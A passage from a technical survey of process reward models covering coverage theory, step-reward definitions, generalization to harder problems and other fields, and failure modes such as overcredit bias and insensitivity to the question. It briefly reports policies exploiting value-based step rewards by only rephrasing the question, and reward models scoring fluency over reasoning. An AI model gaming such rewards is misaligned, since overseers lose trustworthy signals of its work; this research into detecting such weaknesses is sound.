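Theorem 1 also requires the true reward to be one of the candidates in R. For a PRM, this means that some setting of its parameters would score every step correctly. Such a setting may not exist for a subject that its pretraining left out. Chen and colleagues allow the candidates to be slightly wrong, but their bound multiplies this error by C_cov × H² and a logarithmic factor, so poor coverage can also magnify the reward model's own errors. With ten steps and a coefficient of 2, the multiplier is 200 before the logarithmic factor and any constants.

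### Advantages and values as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards based on rollout estimates of a step's value or its advantage (the change in value). They asked whether a policy that maximizes the sum of these estimates also maximizes the true reward.

If the process rewards are exact advantages, their average sum ranks policies in the same order as expected return J, whichever policy μ completes the solutions. This is because the average sum of μ's advantages along the solutions of a policy π equals J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) is the same for every π.

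Values can change the ranking. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first step leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 from b, and 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The completing policy μ goes to b and would take the worse option in either state, so the step to b has a value of 0 and the step to c a value of 1/2.

| Path | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
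|---|---|---|---|
| b, better option | **1** | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = **1** |
| b, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = **7/6** | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on values goes to c and earns 2/3, although it could have earned 1. The sum of values counts part of the reward at c twice, once when the policy arrives and again when it collects the reward. The sums of advantages equal the true rewards here because μ earns nothing. In a reasoning task, b would be a good approach that the completing model cannot finish.

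Jia and colleagues call the common practice of using estimated values as rewards theoretically incorrect. Their counterexample proves that the practice can fail, but not that it usually does. It applies to reinforcement learning that sums the values, not to ranking finished solutions by their last value. Setlur and colleagues saw the failure in practice, in policies that only rephrased the question.

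The result for advantages also depends on coverage. If the rewards only approximate the advantages, the policy's loss can be as large as 2H√C times the typical size of the error, plus any loss from imperfect training. C is the largest state-action ratio between any possible policy and the data used to measure that error. For long texts, C may be so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. The theorem also gives no guidance on which μ to use, although the choice mattered a lot in Setlur and colleagues' experiments.

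### Claims of an exponential gap

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that outcome labels become useless for judging early steps in a long solution. The preprint comes from operations research and treats reasoning as a production line with an inspection only at the end. Suppose that someone wants to tell from outcomes whether step t was good or bad. The two possibilities lead to different states at first, but each later step blurs the difference, because solutions recover from bad steps and go wrong after good ones. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each later step, the number of outcome labels must be at least

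n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²),

where Δ² measures the initial difference and ε is the accepted error rate. With a million labels and a Δ² of 0.1, it is possible to judge steps up to about 110 steps from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of labels adds fewer than seven steps in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

Checking an intermediate step restarts the decay, so not every step needs a label. For a 100-step solution with an η of 0.7, Emadi's formula gives a minimum of three evenly spaced checks.

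The bound assumes that prefixes can be grouped by meaning so that the next group depends only on the current one. It also assumes that the two possibilities differ only at step t, that every later step loses some information, and that the test uses only outcome labels.

The restriction to outcome labels is the most doubtful for language models, because a reward model also takes the text of the steps as input. It could learn from late steps that a badly expanded bracket is an error, and recognize the same mistake in an early step. This may partly explain why Uesato and colleagues' ORM scored steps well after training mostly on final answers, though the solutions were also short.

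Emadi explains the conflict with Jia and colleagues' result by arguing that concentrability grows exponentially when each of many steps may fail. The argument holds if the state is the whole text, but loss of information does not by itself imply poor coverage. One sufficient condition Emadi gives for this loss is that every group of prefixes can follow every other with at least some minimum probability. The old policy then reaches every group at least that often, however long the solution is.

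The two papers also address different questions. If the policy that generated the data succeeds about as often after a bad step as after a good one, a method can predict that policy's success without being able to judge the step. The step could still matter a great deal to a better policy that makes fewer mistakes later on.

Emadi's main tests of the decay used simulated chains that satisfied the assumptions, and the results matched the formula almost exactly. Emadi also tested related claims on language models' solutions to GSM8K problems. In one set of 50 solutions, 16% had mostly correct steps but a wrong answer. This illustrates the difference between adding step rewards and multiplying them. If a policy has an independent 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions are correct throughout.

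In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives a gap of order n/log n between outcome and process supervision for chains of n steps, provided that the steps are not redundant. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. This gap is polynomial, so it is compatible with Jia and colleagues' conclusion. Chen and colleagues do prove an exponential gap, but for a problem with only two steps, where the reward depends on d features. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d for outcome rewards but roughly as d² for step rewards.

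Poor coverage also limits search, by increasing the number of attempts needed rather than the number of training labels. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) includes a proof that a method that can check only finished solutions needs on the order of C checks, where C is the trajectory coefficient between the ideal distribution of solutions and the policy's own. The proof uses random strings made from two symbols, much like the ten-step example.

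Step scores avoid this much searching only if they distinguish the right prefix from the others early enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a case in which every prefix has the same score for the first two-thirds of the solution. After that, scores rise along one prefix and fall along all the others. With T steps and L options at each, a search may have to try on the order of L^(2T/3) prefixes to find the right one. For 30 steps with two options each, that is about a million prefixes.

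## Do step scores stay accurate on harder problems, other models' solutions and other fields?

A trained PRM can do better than the theory's coefficients suggest, because it may detect a familiar kind of mistake in a problem it has never seen. In experiments, PRMs lose accuracy on harder problems, and how much they lose depends heavily on how researchers labelled the training steps. PRMs trained on mathematics are useful for physics and code but add little in law or history.

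### Fresh exam questions

Lightman and colleagues used Advanced Placement (AP) exams and AMC contests released after they had compiled the pretraining data, so the models could not have memorized the questions. The policy generated 100 solutions to each question, and each method selected one answer.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
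| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(Lightman and colleagues write that there were 224 questions, but the four exams add up to 234, and the overall percentages fit that total.)

"Let's Verify Step by Step" concludes that the PRM can tolerate "a modest amount of distribution shift", and the test results support the word "modest". The PRM answered about 27 more questions correctly than the majority vote did. About 17 of those came from the AMC contests, which are the closest of the four test sets to the competition problems in PRM800K. The other 10 or so came from the three AP exams, which had 150 questions in total.

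The PRM's lead on AMC is large partly because majority voting did so badly there. A vote fails whenever most attempts are wrong, but a PRM can still pick out a rare correct solution. Lightman and colleagues saw this on MATH too, where their PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the policy solved only a few percent of the time.

The test used new questions, but the solutions came from the same policy that generated the solutions in PRM800K. The test also checked only final answers.

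### Harder mathematics and the choice of labels

Zhang and colleagues used *ProcessBench*, which tests how well a model judges individual steps, to compare four PRMs trained on different labels. One was trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. Two were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from a judge and the other with labels from rollouts. The fourth was trained on about 440,000 samples from the public Math-Shepherd dataset, which also has rollout labels. The table gives their F1 scores.

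| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen team's rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

On grade-school problems from GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels scored highest of the four. But on olympiad problems, it scored less than half as high as the one trained on human labels.

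Both rollout-trained PRMs score badly on hard problems, but for opposite reasons. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first wrong step, and the second is the share of correct solutions it passed.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
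| Judge | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Qwen team's rollouts | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |

The Math-Shepherd PRM accepts nearly every solution. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in only about 30 of 759 flawed solutions. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels rejects too many correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it wrongly flagged an error in about 199 of 339.

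Rejecting too many steps also lowers a PRM's score on flawed solutions. If the error is in step 6 and the PRM marks a correct step 3 as wrong, it gets no credit. Some of this PRM's low score may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off, and a more lenient one might improve its scores on both correct and flawed solutions.

Longer solutions explain little of the decline. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so a PRM has more chances to mark a correct step as wrong on the harder set. If the Qwen team's rollout PRM made this error at the same rate per step on both sets, it would have passed about 85% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, but it passed 41.3%.

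The difficulty of the training problems is a likely cause of the two opposite failures, though this explanation is a conjecture. On problems as easy as Math-Shepherd's, rollouts tend to label wrong steps as correct. If the Qwen team's larger collection includes problems that its completing model could rarely solve, rollouts on those problems labelled many correct steps as wrong, and the PRM may have learned to associate hard-looking mathematics with errors.

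More rollout labels did not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues' first attempt used about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, and its average F1 was 40.2. The much smaller set of 860,000 solutions gave 40.1.

### What the human labels imply about coverage

PRM800K was the narrowest of the four training sets, with problems from one source and solutions from one policy, yet the PRM trained on it held up best on olympiad problems. This suggests that breadth helps little if the labels measure the wrong thing. Human labels record whether a step is correct, but rollout labels record a model's chance of success, which also depends on how hard the problem is.

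The comparison between judge labels and the Qwen team's rollout labels supports this view most clearly. Both training sets used the same problems and solutions, so their coverage was identical. Changing only the labels raised the F1 on OlympiadBench from 19.4 to 39.4.

The human labels' lead over the judge labels is harder to interpret, because the two sets of labels also covered different solutions. Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions with convincing mistakes when they built PRM800K. In a smaller experiment with automatic labels, they estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was as useful for training as about 2.6 labels on uniformly chosen solutions. Some of the human labels' advantage may therefore come from the choice of solutions rather than from human labelling.

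The results also don't show that coverage is unimportant. The PRM with human labels correctly located 53.1% of first errors on GSM8K but only 29.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. It failed there mostly by letting mistakes through, since it still passed 86.3% of the correct solutions. All of these PRMs started from models that had already learned a lot of mathematics, which probably made up for some of what the labels lacked.

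### Newer scores on *ProcessBench*

Better labels have narrowed but not closed the gap between easy and hard problems. Zhang and colleagues' released PRMs, which were trained only on samples where the judge and the rollouts agreed, scored about 16 points lower on the harder Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, compared with a drop of about 24 points for the PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
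|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM, 7 billion parameters | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM, 72 billion parameters | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as a judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The larger PRM scored higher than the smaller one on both sets, but its score fell by as much from one set to the other. o1-mini's score fell by only 10.8 points. Zheng and colleagues had already noticed that the scores of the PRMs available in 2024 fell more steeply than those of the best general models acting as judges. They attribute the judges' better results to the reasoning these models write before giving a verdict.

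Results from 2026 support this. Fan and colleagues' reward model, which also reasons before giving its verdict, averaged 85.2. *GPRM* (2026) also has the model write out a judgement of each step, and adds each verdict to the record the model reads before judging the next step.

Training data still strongly affects PRMs that give scores directly. Gan and colleagues' PRM beat Zhang and colleagues' by 4.2% on the MATH part of the test, using far fewer step labels, all from MATH problems, but the PRM with large-scale step labels had the higher overall average. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces rollout counts with an automatic label that favours steps leading towards the known answer, and reports better F1 than rollout labels on both familiar and unfamiliar problem sets.

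Some later benchmarks are harder because they include more kinds of mistakes, not harder problems. Their scores are not directly comparable with the scores above. For example, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* explains that *PRMBench* takes the arithmetic mean of its two component scores, so it penalizes an unbalanced process reward model (PRM) less than *ProcessBench* does.

### Training on easy problems only

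*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately separated easy training problems from hard test problems, which Zhang and colleagues' comparison was not designed to do. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The researchers gave their models solutions, answers and step labels for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. This setup imitates a future in which people can check an AI system's work on easy tasks but not on hard ones. The researchers expected reward models to generalize better to the hard problems than policies would, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

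The experiments used the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a family of language models for mathematics. They chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting beat an ordinary majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the 500 test problems. A majority vote among 256 solutions, also from models trained only on easy problems, reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data.

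This is good evidence that the scores remained useful on levels 4 and 5, but it measures final answers. Sun and colleagues saw similar results with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, but the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on that dataset found hardly any of the errors in solutions to olympiad problems.

Sun and colleagues also used their PRMs as rewards. They compared policies trained only on easy problems with policies trained on all the problems. For the hard problems, the PRM alone supplied the reward. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO is Direct Preference Optimization. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter policies.

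| Step labels | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None beyond imitation | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy problems, answer checks | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PRM800K | PPO, all problems, PRM added | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | None beyond imitation | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | PPO, easy problems, answer checks | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | PPO, all problems, PRM added | 53.8% | 16.0% |
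| Math-Shepherd | DPO, easy problems, PRM added | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Math-Shepherd | DPO, all problems, PRM added | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The best policies solved 34.0% of all the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier policy trained on every level. The results on hard problems are weak evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that PRM rewards help more than answer checks on hard tasks. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so in both PPO comparisons, adding the PRM and the hard problems raised the number of hard problems solved by about two. Most of the improvement came on the easy levels. With DPO, adding hard problems reduced the number of hard problems solved by about 14.

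The change in difficulty was also mild, since Levels 3 and 5 of MATH come from the same kind of contest. The increase in difficulty from MATH to Omni-MATH is larger. Sun and colleagues found that their policies also lost little from training only on easy problems, at most 3.2 points when the 34-billion-parameter model answered once. They tested programming problems too, but with outcome reward models, so that result isn't evidence about step labels.

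### Solutions by other models

Zhu and colleagues treat unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps as separate shifts, but *ProcessBench* combines them. The PRM with human labels was trained on solutions written by a GPT-4 model, but every solution it scored in *ProcessBench* came from a Qwen or Llama model.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that rollout labels are especially vulnerable to a change in which model writes the solutions, because the labels depend so heavily on one model. But a change of writer alone does not seem to break a rollout-trained PRM. GSM8K's test solutions came from all twelve writers, and the Qwen team's rollout PRM had the highest F1 of the four there. The change may still do damage on hard problems, where models' approaches differ more and a stronger or weaker model would have a very different chance of finishing the solution.

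The F1 scores cannot show whether step scores stay accurate on other models' solutions, because they pool the solutions from all the models. Separate scores for each model would be noisy. For example, one of the Llama models contributed only 19 correct solutions to Omni-MATH.

Sun and colleagues tested each reward model on solutions written by a policy of the other size. The 34-billion-parameter reward model greatly improved the choice among the smaller policy's solutions. The 7-billion-parameter reward model still helped the larger policy, which is encouraging for supervising strong models with weaker ones. But both models belonged to the same family and had trained on similar solutions, so their styles were probably close.

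### From mathematics to code

The most favourable result for transfer to another field comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They trained one PRM on mathematical solutions and another on programming solutions, both starting from a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They then used each PRM to select among programs written by three different models. The table shows the average accuracy across four programming benchmarks.

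| Model that wrote the programs | Single answer | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons and worse in two. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of robust generalization between the two fields.

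The mathematics PRM may also have matched the code PRM because its training labels were better, which would compensate for the difference in subject. The mathematical data drew on PRM800K's human labels and Math-Shepherd, and the researchers' preferred version kept only steps where several language models agreed about the error. Language models both wrote and labelled the programming solutions. The mathematics PRM clearly beat the majority vote for the two Coder models, so some of its ability did carry over to programming. It is unknown how much a well-labelled code PRM would have added.

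All these figures count final results, so they do not show that a PRM trained on mathematics can find the faulty step in a programmer's reasoning.

### From mathematics to law, history and biology

Zeng and colleagues found much weaker transfer in *VersaPRM*. They took up to 150 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 college subjects and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write the solutions. They compared a majority vote among 16 solutions with a vote weighted by math PRMs' scores. One PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. The paper describes the other, from the Qwen team, as trained on PRM800K, so it is probably the human-labeled PRM that performed so well on olympiad problems. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

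| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd PRM | PRM800K PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.40 | +0.71 |

The PRMs helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve a lot of calculation. This agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results on the AP exams. The gains in the other subjects were close to zero.

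Weighted voting makes these results look better than they are. If a PRM can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones in a subject and gives them all the same score, a weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote, so the change is zero rather than negative. Best-of-N relies on the PRM's scores alone, so it lacks this protection. When Zeng and colleagues used best-of-N, the public mathematical PRMs failed to beat the majority vote both in subjects close to mathematics and in those far from it.

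Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on labelled solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. To test whether VersaPRM's advantage came from familiarity with multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of the subjects, they trained two more PRMs on equal amounts of the new data. One was trained only on mathematics questions and the other on a random mixture of subjects, with the multiple-choice format equally common in both sets. The PRM trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics too.

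### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues differ in more than the field that they test.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New fields | Programming | 13 college subjects |
| Starting model of the mathematical PRM | General, 72 billion parameters | The Qwen PRM: specialized in mathematics, 7 billion parameters |
| Training data | PRM800K and Math-Shepherd | PRM800K or Math-Shepherd |
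| What counts as success | The program works | The chosen option is right |

How well step scores carry over to other fields probably depends heavily on the starting model. A general model with 72 billion parameters has been trained on a great deal of code, so mathematical labels may only have to teach it what a bad step looks like. A small model specialized in mathematics has learned less about other subjects. Zeng and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained a version of VersaPRM from a Qwen mathematical model instead of a general Llama model. It did worse despite training on the same labelled solutions from all 14 subjects, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

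The fields also differ in how closely they resemble mathematics. A step in an explanation of a program often follows from the steps before it, as in algebra, so a reader who knows the programming language can check it by reasoning. A step in a legal argument may instead depend on a rule that the problem doesn't state, and practice in checking deductions doesn't help a reader notice when a solution states that rule incorrectly.

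An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from the same large general model and testing it on both code and law. Until that is done, the results suggest only that a mathematical PRM should be useful in a new field if the reasoning there is mostly deduction or calculation and the underlying model already performs well in that subject.

Collecting labels in a new field is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the steps, using detailed definitions and the correct answer to each question. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of the solutions that the model had marked as fully correct. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The model could label law or history steps reasonably well only with help that would be missing in open-ended work.

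### Long solutions that correct themselves

Most of this evidence comes from short solutions. None of the twelve models that wrote the *ProcessBench* solutions was trained to reason at length, and even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, only 7.5% have 15 steps or more. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write far longer solutions that try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a PRM whose labels stop at the first error gets no training on the steps that follow it.

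VersaPRM's labels have this gap too. In the labelling prompt, the researchers told the judge that a good step can correct an earlier mistake. But they then discarded every step after the first bad one, so the PRM's training data contained no labelled corrections of bad steps.

Zeng and colleagues nevertheless tried VersaPRM on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. To limit costs, they used only the law questions (about 145), with 16 solutions each. Weighting votes by VersaPRM's scores worked slightly better than either majority voting or weighting by a mathematical PRM's scores, a finding they call preliminary. This shows that VersaPRM's scores contained some information about which answers were right, but not that it could follow R1's changes of direction.

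The programming results from Chen and colleagues include another model that reasons at length, QwQ-32B-Preview. The mathematics PRM beat the majority vote by 4.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, by 2.4 for the 32-billion-parameter one and by only 1.1 for QwQ. On one of the four benchmarks, it did slightly worse than the vote on QwQ's programs. Long solutions may be harder for a PRM to score, or QwQ's majority vote may have left fewer mistakes to fix. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

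Chen and colleagues also compared the solutions their PRMs chose by measuring how similarly a language model's parameters respond to different solutions. By this measure, the solutions chosen by the mathematics PRM and the code PRM resembled each other more than unselected solutions from the two fields did. In one example, a solution in which the model stopped to rethink its approach received a higher score. Favoring such solutions could help a PRM in any field, because solutions in which the model checks its work are probably right more often. But the example had a correct answer, so it doesn't show whether the PRM was responding to a successful correction or only to the words that usually introduce one.

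## What mistakes do process reward models make on unfamiliar reasoning?

Most process reward models (PRMs) accept many wrong steps that look plausible, and they miss some kinds of flaw almost entirely. They can also rank solutions without using the question, and few have learned to score steps that follow a mistake. Broader training data would fix some of these problems, but others come from the training method or the meaning of the labels and would remain even if the data covered every case. The most informative experiments keep the training solutions fixed and change only the labels or the training method, so wider coverage cannot explain any improvement.

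### Plausible but wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to score wrong steps too highly "overcredit bias". They measured it on *PRMBench*, the benchmark of deliberately inserted flaws. The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that a model accepts.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
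|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

GenPRM is an exception, because it rejects almost half of the correct steps.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias towards accepting steps partly to the balance of the training data, since about 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. When a PRM cannot distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, it learns to score them all at about 0.73, so it accepts every one at a cut-off of 0.5. Unfamiliar reasoning probably makes this worse by giving the PRM more steps that it cannot distinguish.

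This explanation fits PRMs trained on PRM800K better than it fits the Qwen PRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained on their own filtered data.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives in best-of-N. Suppose a reward model either accepts or rejects each solution, and 30% of the policy's solutions are right. If the model accepts every right solution and half of the wrong ones, the chosen solution is right only 46% of the time, however many solutions the policy generates. If the model instead rejects half of the right solutions and all of the wrong ones, the chosen solution is right over 99% of the time with 32 solutions, because one accepted solution is enough.

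That contrast holds only when the other error is zero. A model that accepts half of the wrong solutions and rejects half of the right ones succeeds 30% of the time, no better than picking at random. All of these PRMs have some false positives, so false negatives also lower the highest success rate they can reach.

### Training on comparisons

The correction that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains a PRM to compare two possible next steps after the same prefix. If r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

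L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores. If the correct step has 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 hard towards zero, although the ranking is already right. The comparison loss only widens the gap.

PRM800K's labels supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers created more by taking a later step from the same solution and treating it as a wrong next step, which raised the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. In the algebra problem from the earlier sections, for example, "So x = 14" would be a wrong continuation of line 1 because it skips the work in between.

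They then discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because they considered these pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. This removed the clearest cases of over-crediting, the problem the training was meant to fix. The PRM learned from the remaining pairs in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest.

| Version of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
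|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Usual loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Comparison loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra examples barely helped when the model was trained with the usual loss. The comparison loss helped more with a tenth as many pairs, and combining the two helped most. Missing cases therefore explain only part of the over-crediting, since changing the training method helped much more with similar data.

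PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps as the original PRM did. Agrawal and colleagues show that it makes a better trade-off than the original at many cut-offs on *PRMBench*, so it has not simply become stricter there. On the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*, three rounds of training raised the share of first errors found from 54.6% to 58.5% but lowered the share of correct solutions passed from 85.5% to 72.6%. PRISM found about 26 more errors and rejected about 44 more correct solutions. F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench and hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH. Agrawal and colleagues claim in their abstract that F1 improved on both benchmarks, but their appendix does not support this for *ProcessBench*.

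PRISM chose better solutions in both best-of-N and guided search. The best-of-N gains on MATH were largest when a Llama model wrote the solutions, which were less familiar to a PRM from the Qwen family. This is consistent with over-crediting growing as coverage falls, although the test used only 100 MATH problems.

### Solutions that agree with themselves

A solution can be free of contradictions and still answer the wrong question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid or changed parts of reward models' input to test how much the models rely on the question. The table shows the average accuracy of the solutions the models chose on four mathematical benchmarks. The Skywork PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose among 16 solutions by a Qwen model. The other two chose among eight solutions by a small Llama model.

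| What the reward model reads | Skywork PRM | RLHFlow PRM | RLHFlow ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 |

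The reward models kept most of their usefulness without the question. The Llama results show this more clearly than the Skywork column, where selection gained only about two points, leaving little room for differences. The outcome reward model (ORM) shows the same pattern, so step labels are not the cause.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence more than they check reasoning against the problem. The models do assess coherence, but the tests show that they also use the question when they have one. Replacing the question with one from another problem eliminated all of the benefit for the Llama solutions. Changing the numbers in a question altered the Skywork PRM's scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K.

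Another, less worrying reason that removing the question does so little harm is that solutions usually repeat the facts they use. In the algebra problem, a reader who sees only 5x = 2(3x − 7) followed by 5x = 6x − 7 can find the mistake without knowing what x stands for. But the reader needs the question to catch a misreading of it. If line 1 gave the denominator as 7x − 3 and every later line followed correctly, nothing in the solution would reveal the error.

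### What changes when someone edits the solution

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran similar tests on two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from *ProcessBench* and measured how much the scores changed.

When GPT-4o reworded steps, made them longer or shorter, or reordered the sentences within a step without changing the mathematics, neither PRM's average score moved by more than 0.04. Other edits, such as pairing a solution with an unrelated question or inserting a false assumption, should have lowered the scores sharply. The paper's text, figure captions and summary table are not fully consistent about which PRM missed which of these corruptions, but all three show that detection was uneven and that the Skywork PRM penalized false assumptions only weakly.

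Tiwari and colleagues describe current PRMs as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers. For fixed solutions, that is too strong. A good verifier should also ignore changes of wording, and a model that judged only fluency would not have caught any of the corruptions except by accident. (Their case is stronger when a policy trains against the scores.)

Another possible reason for the Skywork PRM's leniency is that it predicts the chance of reaching the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o inserted the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 into a solution, which then continues its calculation. If no later step uses the assumption, the answer doesn't change. A PRM that predicts success would then probably lower its score little, if at all, even if its training data contained thousands of similar cases.

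### Why ordinary data can teach a shortcut

Missing coverage is a more likely cause when a PRM neglects the question. *RRM* (2024) explains the general problem for reward models that learn which of two responses people prefer. If 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer response. The paper proves that ordinary training data cannot always show whether length affects the label or is only correlated with quality.

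A process reward model (PRM) may also fail to check whether a solution addresses the question it was given. PRM training sets normally pair each solution with the problem it was written for, so they contain few cases in which every line follows from the last but the solution belongs to a different problem. A PRM can therefore do well in training by checking the lines against each other, without comparing them to the question. Even if the data contains many similar questions and solutions, it may lack the mismatched pairs that would make this comparison necessary.

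A direct test would be to pair sound solutions with the wrong questions, label them as wrong, and retrain the PRM on them. Xu and colleagues recommend training on counterfactual examples but did not try it. PRISM does something similar by adding pairs in which a valid step follows a prefix where it does not belong. Those examples helped little with the usual loss, so adding the missing data may not be enough unless the training method also makes the PRM compare the step with its context.

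### Kinds of error that the labels leave out

PRMs also miss some kinds of flaw much more often than others. *PRMBench* has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps and sorts the flaws into eight kinds. The table shows the share of flawed steps that each of four models caught, for three of those kinds and the whole benchmark.

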